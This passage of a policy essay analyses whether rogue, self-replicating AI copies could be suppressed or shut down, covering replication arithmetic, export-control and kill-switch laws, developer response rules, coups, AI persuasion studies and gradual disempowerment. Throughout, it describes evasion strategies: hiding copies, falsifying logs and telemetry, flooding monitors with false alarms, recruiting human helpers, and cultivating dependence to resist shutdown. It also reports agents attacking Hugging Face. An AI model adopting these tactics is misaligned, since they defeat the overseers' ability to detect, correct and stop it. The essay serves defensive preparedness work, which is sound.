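Suppose each copy makes new copies at a rate b per day, and defenders remove copies at a rate r per day. Starting from N₀ copies, the average number after t days is:

N = N₀ × e^((b - r)t)

The numbers in this example are invented. If copies double every 10 days when nobody removes them, b is about 0.069. If a copy lasts 20 days on average before defenders remove it, r is 1/20, or 0.05. The table starts with 100 copies and varies only their average lifetime.

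| Average life of a copy | What happens to the population | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Halves about every 9 days | Probably none |
| 10 days | Halves about every 23 days | 6 |
| 14.4 days | Stays level | 100 |
| 20 days | Doubles about every 36 days | 570 |
| 40 days | Doubles about every 16 days | 5,400 |

The break-even life is 1/b, or 14.4 days. If defenders are equally likely to find a copy on any given day, half the copies with that average life are gone within 10 days, which is also the population's doubling time. So the population shrinks if half of any batch of copies disappears in less than the doubling time. Mandiant's median of 10 days would put defenders at break-even in this example, but the match is a coincidence and not a forecast. Defenders can detect an intruder without removing it, and a rented machine has no victim to raise the alarm.

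Defenders can lower the rate at which copies multiply (b) as well as raise the rate at which they are shut down (r). If stricter customer checks made chips harder to rent, so that the number of copies doubled every 20 days instead of every 10 before counting shutdowns, then copies that lasted 20 days on average would die out.

The calculation helps to separate eradication, which means finding every copy, from suppression, which means removing copies faster than they spread. If the harm depends on how much computing the copies hold in total, suppression is enough, even if defenders miss some copies every day. The single-success claim assumes that defenders need eradication, which is true only if a handful of copies could do something irreparable.

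Under the formula, sustained suppression eventually eradicates the copies. With an average life of 7 days, a thousand copies would be gone in about three months. In practice, defenders would catch the poorly hidden copies first, and the rate of removal would fall as the well-hidden ones remained. Governments might also lose interest once few copies seemed to remain.

A copy that hides well probably can't spread quickly, because breaking into machines and opening accounts expose it. If hidden copies lasted 200 days on average and, before losses, doubled every 100 days, they would survive, but their numbers would double only about once a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so these copies would hold a shrinking share of the world's computing power even while nobody was catching them.

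Acting early helps a great deal, because a small population can die out by luck. With a 20-day life, the population grows on average, but a single escaped copy still has a 72% chance of leaving no surviving descendants, since defenders may remove it before it spreads. If ten copies escape, the chance that they all die out is only about 4%.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* also raises the worry that removing copies would select for tougher ones, because those better at hiding or earning money would outcompete the rest. Hintze gives a good reason to doubt the strong version of this. Evolution needs variation, and a copied weight file is identical to its parent. A model could instead train its offspring on its own output, but when Hintze tried this with one of the smallest available language models, training took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the offspring acquired only part of its parent's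 knowledge.

Removal could favour copies with better methods even if the models themselves never became more capable. In the Palisade tests, copies with the same weights had different settings and start-up scripts, and an agent could also pass on notes about what had worked. Identical weights also help defenders, because a technique that exposes one copy may well expose all of them.

### From survival to lasting control

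A copy that nobody can find has lasting control of the machine it runs on and nothing else. To gain power over people, it would need far more resources, most of which others control. A thousand set-ups like Hyperstack's would need 32,000 H100 chips and cost about $560 million a year to rent. They could support a considerable workforce, since each could run many agents at once, but 32,000 chips is only about twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.

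Legitimate companies already struggle with gaps in computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Rogue copies would be worse off than either company because they couldn't buy chips openly. Developers and states could run better models in far greater numbers and use some of them to hunt for the copies. They could also tighten control over new chips as the threat became clearer, so the copies' position would tend to worsen over time.

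People who take the threat seriously have several answers to this, one of which is that the copies could steal the computing power they can't buy. But most AI chips sit in large data centres, where somebody pays for every hour and notices when the machines slow down. Copies could probably take a little from many owners for a long time, but taking a lot would reveal where they are, and the owners could still switch the machines off. Theft could plausibly keep the copies running, but it would be a poor way for them to catch up.

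Human customers would be useful to copies running beyond the developer's reach. A copy that does good work cheaply might find people willing to pay it without asking who runs it. A paying customer can also supply a bank account and a company name, and has a reason not to report the copy to the police. A government might even shelter copies for their hacking skills. The government would then be in charge of them, at least in theory, but the developer would be no closer to shutting them down. With enough support of this kind, the copies' share of the world's computing would no longer be limited to what they could hide.

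Rogue copies could also wait for better open-weight models, which come out every few months, and download them as easily as anyone else. But a new model wouldn't necessarily share the old one's aims. When Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen on a hacked server, it created a working copy of Qwen, with whatever instructions Opus had given it. A rogue copy that upgrades this way has to retrain its successor or trust it to follow orders, which is much the same problem human developers have with AI.

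Newer models inside the developers would be far more valuable allies to the copies, because they already run on the computing power that the copies lack. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents at leading AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, in which agents run inside the company without its knowledge. The METR team, quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, did not think that agents as of February and March 2026 could have kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down, but warned that this could change quickly. If it does, copies outside could supply the agents inside with money and stolen credentials. Even a developer that had suppressed the copies almost everywhere would then still have to keep the remaining copies from reaching its own machines.

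## Legal authority and the decision to shut a system down

The owner of a data centre can close it in minutes but may not want to, because closing it would lose revenue, customers might sue, and the evidence against any one of them may be thin. Legal authority lets someone else order the owner to act and punish a refusal. It adds little when the owner is already willing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI needed no order to stop its agents once it knew they were attacking someone.

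A month earlier, the US government had forced a less willing company to act. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says Anthropic had already refused a government request to fix a weakness in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model. If that is right, Anthropic withdrew Fable only after the government moved from a request to an order.

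The letter worked quickly because it was an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a company to have an export licence, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had mostly used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, under a power that concerns weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

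The episode is only modest evidence that officials could stop a rogue AI this way. Anthropic was a known company with central control of its models, and it obeyed. The order also concerned who could use the models, so it probably wouldn't have stopped agents working unattended inside the company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that they might include the researchers needed to fix the problem. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored access.

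### Cutting the power within the law

If a developer can't or won't shut down a rogue system, officials might try to cut its power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough. The rules for the grid cover shortages, faults and unpaid bills. According to Heatmap, the people who wrote them did not foresee that a program running in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

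Authority over the grid is also divided. The federal energy regulator oversees connections to the grid, but data centres are end customers, which fall under state jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*. In an emergency, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections and generation. Since May 2025 the department has used it to keep coal plants available past their planned retirement, and opponents are challenging those orders in court (Jones Day, 2026). An order to cut off a single customer because of what its computers are doing would be even harder to defend than these orders, which are meant to keep electricity flowing.

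Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, because even a lawful power cut would leave the backup generators running. A judge could order the data centre's operator to switch off the servers themselves, which would make the generators irrelevant. Courts can act quickly. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. But the applicant still has to know which building to name and bring evidence that the harm comes from there. In Colgan and colleagues' example of the hacking agent, the firm that runs it has only falsified logs to offer.

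Forcing a network disconnection would be harder, because it would require orders to many private companies under legal powers that are unsuitable or untested. Each order would also need a human recipient. In ordinary misuse of AI, a court can order the person responsible to stop, but an order to stop a rogue copy has to go to the owner of the hardware, who may know nothing about the copy.

### Powers aimed at AI itself

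Laws written for AI could remove some of these obstacles. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. According to Goryachev, a technology blogger, the article applies from 2 August 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause titled *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), which is on the UK Parliament's website.

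| Measure | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter (used in June 2026) | Commerce Department | Unpublished | Takes effect at once |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | That the step is necessary and appropriate | No fixed deadline; begins with a request, and refusal can bring a fine |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | That a "covered incident" has occurred | An appeal does not suspend the order |
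| UK last-resort clause (proposal) | Secretary of State | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that AI contributed to a security or operational failure posing a catastrophic risk | No waiting period; report to Parliament within seven days |

The American bill has the most detailed procedure. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the request is refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The shutdown takes effect while the company contests it, so an attacker would gain little by using its developer's lawyers to buy time.

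The bill's definitions are less careful. A covered incident can be an unintended act that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, but it can also be concealment from a monitor, interference with a shutdown, or pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. The last category could include many ordinary malfunctions. Yet the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could include the attack OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face during a test. Lawyers could argue that a test stops being one when it affects a real company, but they would have to do so during the emergency. The text is dated 13 July, before the public knew of the attack, and Congress could still amend it.

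The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The medium-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would not be covered unless the Secretary changed the definition, which the bill allows. Its supplier might well be covered, but does not control the agent. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to shut a system down rather than how to do it. This criticism only partly applies to the bill, which would require developers to maintain the means to stop their models but would place no comparable duty on data centres or electricity companies.

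Sobel's clause would fill that gap by letting the Secretary of State shut down a data centre directly. It would also require operators to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Its weakness is again a definition, which requires the AI behind the emergency to be available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. The clause would not cover a rogue copy that rents a few machines in a British data centre and serves no customers, or a model that a developer uses only internally.

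Lieu compares the American bill with agencies' existing powers to recall contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. The comparison is a good argument for such a power, but it also shows why there are gaps. Recalls apply to products that a company has sold, and Article 93 works in much the same way. A rogue copy, unlike a defective car, can also move while officials gather evidence.

Peers took up the idea of a kill switch in the House of Lords, where Tim Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected it in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is sound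 for blocking a foreign company's service but poor when the computers are in Britain, because no other government could order the building that houses them to close. Legally stopping every copy in Palisade Research's test would have required orders in four countries.

In September, British ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. In October, the government proposed a clause of its own. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections and tests would help officials notice and understand a problem, but they would still need a power to stop it.

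*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. China divides emergency management into prevention, warning, response and recovery. It is less clear which official would order an AI shut down, or on what evidence. Chinese authorities could probably make a domestic company obey faster than American authorities could, but they would depend just as much on someone noticing the problem and reporting it truthfully.

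American states have so far concentrated on incident reporting. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) counts California's Senate Bill 53 among the first laws to address loss of control. The law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but it does not let state officials order a shutdown.

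In early 2025, before these proposals, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American specialists to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, and found limited optimism about them (*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026).

### From the first sign to the switch

To use a legal power to shut a system down, people have to notice that something is wrong, identify the system responsible, agree that the problem is serious enough, give the order and carry it out. These steps mostly happen in sequence, so their delays add up, and an attacker can gain time by prolonging whichever step is easiest to delay.

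Governments are likely to learn of a problem late. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently when tested. The American bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is longer than the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems and long enough for a great deal of copying. An attacker can delay detection by hiding, or by falsifying the logs so that the developer has nothing to report.

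Investigators then have to establish that an AI is acting on its own, and whose AI it is. In July 2026, they didn't establish this until a week after Hugging Face had evicted the agents. The hacking agent in Colgan and colleagues' example works through its firm's verified billing account, so its extortion would look like the firm's own crime. Police would probably open a fraud investigation, which could take months, instead of asking for the servers to be switched off. An attacker could also imitate a known criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, or spread its work across models from several companies so that each company sees only a small part.

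Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels. At level 2, incidents in real use are isolated or sporadic. At level 4, incidents are widespread, with strategic concealment and measurable harm, and by level 5 corrective measures no longer work. A shared scale would reduce some disagreement, but an attacker could stay at level 2 for a long time by spacing out its actions, and defenders would see evidence of concealment only when it had failed.

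People who have the same evidence may disagree about how serious it is even when nobody is trying to confuse them, as Sacks and Anthropic did over a flaw in Fable's safeguards. In June, Sacks described the flaw as enabling a cyber weapon. Anthropic said it exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

A simple calculation shows why doubt is so useful to an attacker. Suppose a shutdown would cost S, and that leaving a rogue system running would cost H. If p is the probability that the system really is rogue, an official who weighs only these costs should order the shutdown when:

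p > S/H

In a hypothetical case, closing a shared data centre would cost $100 million, and a hostile AI agent running there would do another $300 million of damage. Officials should then act once they are more than 33% sure that the agent is hostile. An attacker may keep them below that threshold by giving a plausible innocent explanation. If the agent could do $1 trillion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and an attacker would have to remove almost all suspicion. Doubt therefore protects an attacker best when the harm it seems likely to do is moderate. An attacker can also try to make the potential harm look smaller by appearing less capable or less ambitious.

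Officials have reason to hesitate before ordering a shutdown. If they close a data centre because of a false alarm, the damage is visible and people know whom to blame, while the harm from waiting is uncertain and may come when someone else is in charge. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained that the June order had hurt the people defending networks against attack. Formal authority may also be weaker than it looks. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and saw him return within days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but too little support to keep him out. An AI attacker could exploit officials' hesitation by threatening them or by giving arguments to people who want to keep it running.

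The people who receive a shutdown order have to find everything it covers and show that they have stopped it. The American bill requires a company to confirm that it has complied and the government to verify this through means including audits, telemetry and on-site inspection. On-site inspection is worthwhile because an attacker that has falsified the developer's logs could falsify the telemetry too. A company that uses someone else's model can switch off much less. Goryachev notes that it can revoke an agent's credentials and take it offline in its own systems, but the model belongs to the provider.

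Even a perfect legal power to order a shutdown would hardly have shortened OpenAI's incident, because no official knew there was anything to stop. It would help much more in a case like the one Colgan and colleagues describe, where victims can see the damage and the owner of the hardware does not want to lose a paying customer.

### Developers' emergency plans

Developers can shorten the sequence by deciding in advance what to do when they are unsure. OpenAI's new rule is to pause any seriously suspicious activity that responders can't clear within 30 minutes. This favours the defenders because an attacker can't avoid a pause just by confusing its overseers. It has to convince them within that time that nothing is wrong.

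Such a rule also produces false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Responders would have to clear 100 false alarms a day, which at half an hour each is 50 hours of work. If they fall behind, they must either pause many harmless tasks or start dismissing alerts without checking them. An attacker could try to overload them by deliberately triggering alarms with harmless activity.

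Anthropic can also stall risky actions and alert staff, but Axios reports that the company has concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has patched. Both companies have reason to work on both detection and shutdown, because an attack can succeed if the monitor misses it or if responders let the run continue.

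*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic circuit-breakers for accidents and deliberate, authorised escalation against hostile AI. This distinction makes sense because a hostile AI might learn from an automatic response or trigger it on purpose. But responders often won't know which kind of incident they are facing, so it seems safer to pause the suspect system automatically in either case and keep the slower, authorised process for drastic steps such as closing a data centre.

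Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are privately rehearsing for a rogue AI that attacks banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies (*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). Somani and colleagues had called for regular exercises a year earlier. Private rehearsals will improve a developer's own response, but data centre operators, network companies and judges also need practice, because a shutdown beyond the developer's own machines involves them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated meeting of the US National Security Council on a rogue-AI crisis, which the researchers ran four times.

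### Would the law matter in a real emergency?

Many people would argue that these legal details don't matter, because no president would let a utility regulation prevent the shutdown of a rogue AI. Colgan and colleagues largely agree when the threat is to civilisation, and the calculation above supports them. When the possible harm is enormous, even a small probability of it justifies acting, and most of the people asked to help would probably do so before worrying about liability.

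But ignoring a law only removes a prohibition. Officials still need to know which building to close, and they need a secure line to its night staff and a switch that stops the generators. Those preparations take months, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for them unless a law requires it. A president who sets American law aside also gains no authority over a data centre in another country.

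The reply works least well for the hacking agent that has broken into hospitals and is extorting money while its owner insists that nothing is wrong, because nobody would suspend the law over that. Officials would apply for a court order, the owner's lawyers would ask for proof, and the agent would have that time to rent machines elsewhere. A patient attacker has good reason to look like this kind of problem for as long as it can, so a threat to civilisation may at first look like a moderate and disputed case. A shutdown would be least disruptive and most likely to work during that early period.

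Giving officials more discretion in moderate cases would also be risky. The June order relied on disputed facts and no published standard, and it applied to a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Under the American bill, an order would take effect immediately and any appeal would be decided within days. This is a reasonable answer because a mistaken shutdown would be short. Officials could also act on weaker evidence if they knew they could reverse a mistake within a week.

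## Legitimacy, human helpers and dependence on AI

A court order to close a data centre has no effect until somebody in the building acts on it. Whether they do depends largely on legitimacy, the belief that someone has the right to be obeyed. A night-shift technician who gets a judge's order through the usual channels will probably carry it out without reading the statute, because they accept that courts can give such orders and expect the manager and the police to accept it too. The technician would probably ignore the same instruction from an anonymous caller.

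An AI attacker starts without the recognised authority that human institutions have. Banks freeze accounts for a regulator, engineers reset passwords for their employer and soldiers follow their own officers, but a stranger has to give them some other reason to help. Legitimacy is a defence that covers everyone whose help an attacker might need, and it requires no new equipment. Its weakness is that it depends on people knowing who is making the request.

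### What coups show about obedience

Coups are a well-studied case of a small group trying to take over a chain of command. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compiled a widely used dataset, which they still update. It covers illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to unseat its leader. *Coups and regimes*, which uses the updated data, reports 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. Success rates vary widely by country, from nine of 13 attempts in Haiti to none of 13 in Venezuela.

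Success here means holding power for at least seven days, which is closer to a breach than to lasting control. The 50% rate is also a poor guide to how a randomly chosen plot would do, because plotters mostly strike when they think they can win. On average, a country has had about one coup attempt every 25 years.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) uses 300 hours of interviews with participants and a separate set of 471 coup attempts to explain why half of all coups fail. Singh argues that coups are coordination games rather than battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins. In a coordination game, each person has "an incentive to do what others are doing", a definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. An officer's main concern is to avoid ending up on the losing side.

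An officer who would lose as much by backing a failed coup as by resisting a successful one does best to join whenever the coup looks more likely than not to succeed, whatever the officer thinks of the plotters. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to a review in Australian Outlook, they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined them. Plotters of higher rank succeed more often, presumably in part because other officers find them easier to believe.

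This is why very small forces sometimes win. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, cites successful coups by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. The soldiers in Ghana fought for Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer who had ruled the country for a few months in 1979. The report's other example, in which 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, is less convincing because French troops put M'Ba back in office within days.

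An AI attacker might be very good at convincing officers that a takeover already has their colleagues' support. It could forge messages in commanders' own voices and tell thousands of officers and others, each separately and within the same minute, that the rest had agreed. If it also controlled the network, it could stop them from comparing notes. But if officers can quickly confirm with one another that nobody has defected, the bluff fails, so armies and governments have good reason to keep communication channels that an AI can't access.

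Coups are a poor guide in other respects. Plotters are insiders by definition, and an AI has no rank. An officer who joins a general's coup can hope for a job in the general's government. People who expect an AI to discard its helpers once it has won don't have this usual reason to switch sides. An AI that openly tried to rule would probably succeed much less than half the time. If it hid behind a general, its chances would be closer to the general's. An attacker that wants to destroy something, rather than govern it, doesn't need anyone to obey it afterwards.

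### Getting help from people

The simplest way for an AI to get human help is to pay for it. Renting a server or collecting a parcel requires no loyalty, and a freelancer who gets paid on time may never ask whether the client is a person. Money works less well as the job gets stranger or more dangerous, and few people would hold off the police for an employer they had never met.

Each helper might also reveal the work. If each of 50 helpers has an independent 2% chance of reporting it to somebody who takes it seriously, the chance that at least one does is 64%. An attacker can lower this risk by giving each person a small, ordinary task, as intelligence services have long done with people who don't know whom they are working for.

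Deception lets an attacker exploit legitimacy. An engineer who believes that a request comes from the head of security will carry it out because the engineer respects the chain of command. Calling back on a known number protects better than a general warning about AI, since the engineer does not know that an AI is involved. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested deception in a quiz that paid people for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding, tried to steer the quiz takers towards a right or a wrong answer. The model could be more persuasive than the people.

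A helper whom the attacker has truly persuaded is more useful than one it has tricked, because the persuaded helper may keep helping after learning the truth. The largest tests of AI persuasion come from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

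In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions. In two studies with 14,779 British adults, models spent about seven minutes trying to win support for one of eight petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

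| What the researchers measured | Effect of the AI conversation |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a political statement, average set-up (2025) | +9.4 points |
| The same, estimate for the most persuasive set-up | +15.9 points |
| The same, among people who disagreed at first | +26.5 points |
| Signing a real petition, first study (2026) | +12.8 percentage points |
| Signing a real petition, second study (2026) | +19.7 percentage points |
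| Giving earnings to the petition's sponsor instead of another charity, second study (2026) | +6.1 percentage points |

These are large effects for a few minutes of text. In the 2025 experiments, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. Extra training for persuasion also made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by current standards, at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A rogue copy therefore wouldn't need expensive hardware to be persuasive. It would probably also make many false claims, since the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. About 30% of the factual claims from the single most persuasive set-up were wrong.

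Helping an AI against one's own government is a much bigger step than signing a petition, which takes almost no effort or risk. The researchers also paid people to take part, so they warn that it may be hard to get such attention elsewhere. The effect on signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed most among those who didn't. An attacker that needs people to act would probably do better to mobilise sympathisers than to convert opponents. It might not need many helpers. If one person in 10,000 agreed to help, a million conversations would produce 100 helpers, though many of the other people might report it.

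An attacker could avoid most of this trouble by working through someone people already obey. If a president or chief executive relies on an AI's advice, the AI's preferences can reach everyone else as lawful orders, and nobody further down has to be tricked or paid. Officials who would never take instructions from a machine have no obvious reason to refuse their own minister unless the orders themselves look wrong.

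### When leaders no longer need followers

Officials sometimes refuse orders. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the US attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The third official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry did much to end Nixon's presidency.

Davidson and colleagues cite this episode as an example of a check on power that AI could remove. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler whose AI systems could do all of these jobs would not depend on them. The report is mainly about human attackers. It describes a head of state who fills the army and civil service with AI that obeys one person, and a company boss who trains a hidden loyalty into a model, which passes it on to later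 models until it reaches military systems. It also warns that a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

Most of this also applies to a hostile AI. To take over a human army, it has to convince officers that it is winning. If machines do the fighting, it can hack them or be the model that runs them. A human plotter might even give it access. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that anyone who stages such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time. Davidson and colleagues also expect some such coups to succeed only until the AI systems take power for themselves.

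The argument holds only if AI and robots can replace soldiers and officials, and institutions are willing to deploy them. Armies still consist mostly of people. But the danger could become serious before an army was fully automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. They also want military AI to refuse some orders, even when a commander insists that the orders are legal. This would restore something like the check that human soldiers provide when they refuse to help a commander seize power, but it also lets armed machines disobey, which is dangerous when their judgement is faulty. Dividing command between several people doesn't have this drawback, so it seems the better place to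 start.

### Dependence and the cost of a shutdown

Replacing people with AI also makes switching the AI off more disruptive. A hospital that uses AI only to draft letters will fall behind on its correspondence if it loses the AI for a week. If AI also reads the scans, schedules the operations and orders the drugs, switching it off delays treatment, and the hospital may no longer employ anyone who remembers how to do the work without it. A firm that has let its staff go has the same problem. An army also has to worry that a rival will attack during the outage.

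Under the rule in the previous section, officials should order a shutdown once they put the probability that a system is rogue above S/H, where S is the cost of the shutdown and H is the harm from leaving a rogue system running. As an invented example, suppose that H stays at $300 million while S rises each year because people rely on the system more.

| Year | Cost of a shutdown | Confidence officials need | Confidence they have |
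|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | $200 million | 67% | 40% |
| 3 | $400 million | More than 100% | 60% |

Officials become three times as confident that the system is rogue, but they never have enough reason to act. An attacker in this position benefits from being useful, because it can arouse more suspicion every year without provoking a response, as long as people's dependence on it grows faster than their distrust.

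Keeping H fixed favors the attacker, because an AI that runs more of a hospital can also do more damage there. If S and H grow at the same rate, the threshold stays at 33%. But officials can estimate the cost of an outage fairly well and can only guess at what a hidden attacker might do, so they will probably notice that S has risen before they notice that H has.

Depending on AI in general is also different from depending on one model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers could turn to other models. A hospital that can change suppliers within an hour, or that regularly practises working on paper, keeps S low. But such fallbacks cost money every year and are rarely needed, so they are obvious candidates for cuts. Changing suppliers also doesn't help if the replacement model has the same fault.

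Dependence can also give an attacker human allies without its having to recruit them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and who defend it politically. They would oppose a shutdown for their own reasons, without knowing there was an attacker. If the petition results carry over, they would also be the easiest people for an AI to mobilise. Jedlička thinks an opposing movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy to AI is equally plausible. That movement would push governments to act sooner.

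### Losing influence without a battle

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever attacked them. The economy and the state serve people partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and any firm or country that keeps slower and more expensive humans in charge falls behind its competitors. Culture could also become less responsive to people if AI produces most of what they read and watch. These losses could reinforce one another. For example, people with less money have less political influence, and a government that needs them less has less reason to protect their incomes.

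Neither the single-success claim nor the rival claim fits this process, because there is no intruder to notice or evict and there may be no particular day on which people lose.

Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the argument is unconvincing unless the AI is also misaligned, meaning its aims differ from those its owners intended. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies and other capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. People with money would still influence culture through what they bought. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and if so, would have every reason to cooperate. Davidson expects a small group of people to end up with power, rather than everyone losing it. He guesses that total disempowerment with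 well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong reply to the claim that everybody would lose, but it does little for people who own nothing. It also relies on property rights, which are only as secure as the state that enforces them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He makes a similar point about kings, who went from absolute rulers to figureheads. That comparison is weaker, because English kings did not give up their power peacefully. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688.

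One proposed remedy is to give everyone a personal AI to represent their interests. Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and states would have AI too, and could afford better models. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. A cheap model would have less chance against an expensive one. Kulveit thinks that personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to preserving their influence.

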